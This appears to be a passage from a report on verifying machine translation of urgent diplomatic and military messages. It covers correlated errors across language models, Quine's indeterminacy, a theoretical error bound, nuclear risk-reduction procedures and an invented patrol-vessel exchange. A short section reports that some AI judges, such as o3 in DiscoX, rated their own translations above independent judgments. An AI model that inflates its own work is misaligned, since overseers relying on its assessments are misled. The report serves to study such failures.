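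Some shared errors may be missing from the count. The panel skipped 322 of the 600 translations of these 150 passages because those translations were close to the human versions. A human reader found major errors in 1.5 percent of a separate sample of such translations. At that rate, the 322 would contain about five more major errors, though these passages may be harder than average.

Metzger and colleagues also tested their judges on 300 translations that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. The sample contained 15 major errors, and individual judges missed between 27 and 47 percent of them, so 0.3 is a reasonable value for m. The panel's majority verdict missed five, but it labelled each of those a minor error. An office that stopped for any reported error, major or minor, would therefore have caught all 15, but with many false alarms, because more than a quarter of the panel's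 error labels were wrong. The judges could also compare each translation with three human ones, which nobody has for a new message.

Models' errors overlap much more on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33 percent by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies made the models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, but the best single model reached 90.5 percent. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions.

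Two systems are less likely to make the same mistake by chance when translating a sentence than when answering a question with four options, because a translation can go wrong in far more ways. But choosing between "may" and "will" is close to a multiple-choice question, so agreement between systems should reassure an official more about a long paragraph than about a single verb.

Systems can also overrate their own translations. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), the model that helped choose translations scored the results higher than a separate judge did under all 12 conditions tested. In *DiscoX* (2025), OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first, while human experts ranked them third. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such bias, and Burkert and colleagues found only a tiny one in judges that compared English with English. Checking with a different company's model is an easy precaution, but it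 won't catch errors that all models share.

Adding a different kind of check can catch some of the errors that similar checkers might all miss. *In the Blind* reports that quality estimation models ranked fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations. More models of the same kind might have made the same mistake, but a simple language detector would have caught it.

### Limits in theory

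The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that even perfect evidence might not single out one correct translation. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its parts. Quine held that a linguist could adjust the rest of the translation to fit any of these choices, and that no fact would make one of them right. Critics such as Noam Chomsky replied that evidence never fully settles a scientific theory either, and that translation has no special problem.

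Quine's puzzle matters little to two navies when the words are tied to actions. If two translations agree on which vessels have to be where at 06:00, either will do. The puzzle matters more for a word like "obliged", because no one can point to what it refers to, and its meaning depends on what each side thinks a state owes to others.

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) study mathematically whether software could learn to translate without any translated examples. The method they study picks the translation system whose translations of the source texts are the most plausible statements in the target language. In their example, the sentences describe which fish eat which. If *siarc* occurs twice in one Welsh sentence, and "sharks eat sharks" is the only English sentence that repeats an animal, *siarc*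 probably means "shark".

In one of their models, with at least 99 percent probability, the error rate is at most a constant multiple of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / s).

Here n and r are the numbers of things that the target and source languages can describe, s is the number of source sentences, d is the average number of known facts about each thing, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two languages' facts agree. More text shrinks only the second term. The first term falls only if the languages describe a richer set of facts or have more in common.

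The remaining errors come from words that can be swapped without making the text less plausible. If both languages contained only "sharks eat salmon" and "sharks eat herring", there would be no way to tell which fish was which. A system that always swapped the two would still pass back-translation. "Should" and "must" appear in similar sentences, so a system that relied only on plausibility might confuse them.

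This limit is a bigger obstacle to translating whale sounds than to translating diplomacy, because governments have translated huge amounts of text between the main official languages and people everywhere share much of the same world. The theory becomes more relevant for pairs of languages with few direct translations. It also assumes a hypothetical translator, fluent in both languages, whose version counts as correct. Quine would have questioned whether only one version can be correct.

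### What working procedures add

Procedures can make up for some of what software lacks, partly by letting bilingual people work before or after a crisis. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Procedure | What it catches | What it misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the source text with every translation | Nothing by itself, but it makes other checks possible | Everything, if nobody looks at it | Seconds |
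| A separate translator for each side | One translator's mistakes or tampering | Errors that both translators share | Minutes with software |
| Agreed bilingual forms | Errors in times, places and other set fields | Anything without a field, and wrongly filled fields | A few minutes, after months of negotiation |
| A shared glossary | Wrong translations of known difficult terms | New terms and errors in the rest of the sentence | Seconds, after months of work |
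| Each side restating what it understood | Misunderstandings that would change what the recipient does | Tone, and errors that the reply's translation reverses | One more exchange of messages |
| Later audit by bilingual experts | Shared errors and systematic distortion | The crisis already under way | Days or weeks |

Sending the source text and using separate translators work best together. The sender's software produces one translation, and the recipient's software produces another from the source text. The recipient can then compare the two versions in their own language without needing to read the sender's language.

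The best-tested agreed forms are those of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed in September 1987 to set up. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) explains that the two governments negotiate the format of each notification in advance. US staff translate incoming messages around the clock, and the line is tested every two hours. The two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START nuclear treaty by the time Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

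Most of this traffic is routine. In 2022 the US centre handled 2,073 New START notifications but only 12 service and miscellaneous messages. It therefore gets much less practice with the free-form messages that a crisis might require. The United States sent one on 11 September 2001 to tell Russia that it had raised its forces to the alert level DEFCON 3 and that this was "not directed at Russia". The short, plain wording probably helped the translators as much as the system did.

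A form only helps if it reaches the right people. In 1995 Norway notified Russia's foreign ministry before launching a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russia's early warning system detected the launch, and President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have passed the notice on, which is plausible because the centre is part of the defence ministry.

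In 2020 a group of research organisations proposed CATALINK, a simple emergency device for the leaders of nuclear-armed states. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) estimates that writing, sending and reading a message would take about ten minutes, including an initial human translation, if the recipient is ready for it. It would be much faster to send a short code for a message that both sides had translated and stored in advance. The risk would then be choosing the wrong message rather than mistranslating it, but this method covers only situations that planners have foreseen. For everything else, the proposal requires "no erroneous translations" but doesn't explain how to achieve this.

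Glossaries help most with words that two governments already know to be difficult. Chatham House suggests that experts from India and Pakistan write a joint glossary of nuclear terms suited to their region, instead of relying on Western vocabulary. Discussing the terms might be as useful as the glossary, because it would show each side which words the other understands differently.

A recipient who restates a message should describe what they intend to do. Repeating the original sentence is only another back-translation, which could turn a mistaken "must" back into "should" and hide the error. A plan to leave in the afternoon would show the sender that an earlier deadline had been mistranslated. However, a government may not want to reveal its plans, and one that has decided to ignore the warning will probably not reply.

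An audit is the only procedure here that can measure m and c. Bilingual experts can plant known errors in test messages and count how many each checker misses and how many all of them miss. They can also read a random sample of real messages. If they find no critical errors in 300 messages, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it's below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 messages, and a rarely used channel might take years to carry that many.

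### The patrol-vessel message, checked

In this invented exchange, the sending navy's duty officer reads only English and the receiving navy's reads only Korean. Their governments have agreed on a form and a glossary in both languages. The message is "Unless your patrol vessels leave the area by 06:00, we may be obliged to respond."

1. **02:00.** The sender fills in the form: patrol vessels, the coordinates of the area, "leave", 06:00 UTC, and "possible" for the response. The original sentence, which has no time zone, goes in the space for free text.
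2. **02:05.** The sender's software translates the sentence into Korean. Another company's model translates it back as "we will be obliged to respond". The officer cannot tell which step is wrong, so she also translates a version with "will" in place of "may". The two Korean sentences are identical, so the translation software has lost the difference.
3. **02:10.** She rewrites the ending as "it is possible that we will be obliged to respond". The Korean now changes when she replaces "possible" with "certain", and the back-translation says "possible". She sends the form, the English sentence and the Korean translation.
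4. **02:15.** The recipient's software makes its own Korean translation from the English. It says "retaliate" where the sender's version says "respond". The recipient can see the conflict but not who is right, so he looks up "respond" in the glossary and finds the milder Korean word.
5. **02:25.** He replies that his patrol vessels will leave before 06:00 UTC, and that he understands the other navy has not yet decided what to do if they stay.
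6. **02:40.** The sender reads the reply in English and confirms it with a prearranged code.

If the Korean had used "if" instead of "unless", it would have contradicted the word "leave" on the form. If both officers had overlooked that, the reply would have been that the vessels were staying.

The checks took 40 minutes and left more than three hours to find a linguist. If the deadline had been half an hour away, the officers might have had time only for the form and the code. The form also required the sender to give a time zone and say how certain the response was. That helped here, but a government that wanted to stay vague would have to leave those fields blank, and the recipient would notice.

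Weeks later, bilingual auditors read the messages and find an error. Both systems had translated "obliged" with a Korean word for a legal duty, so the warning read as if a treaty required the sender to act. Everyone missed this because the return model had turned the word back into "obliged", the two Korean versions matched, and the recipient's plan did not depend on it. The auditors add "obliged" to the glossary.
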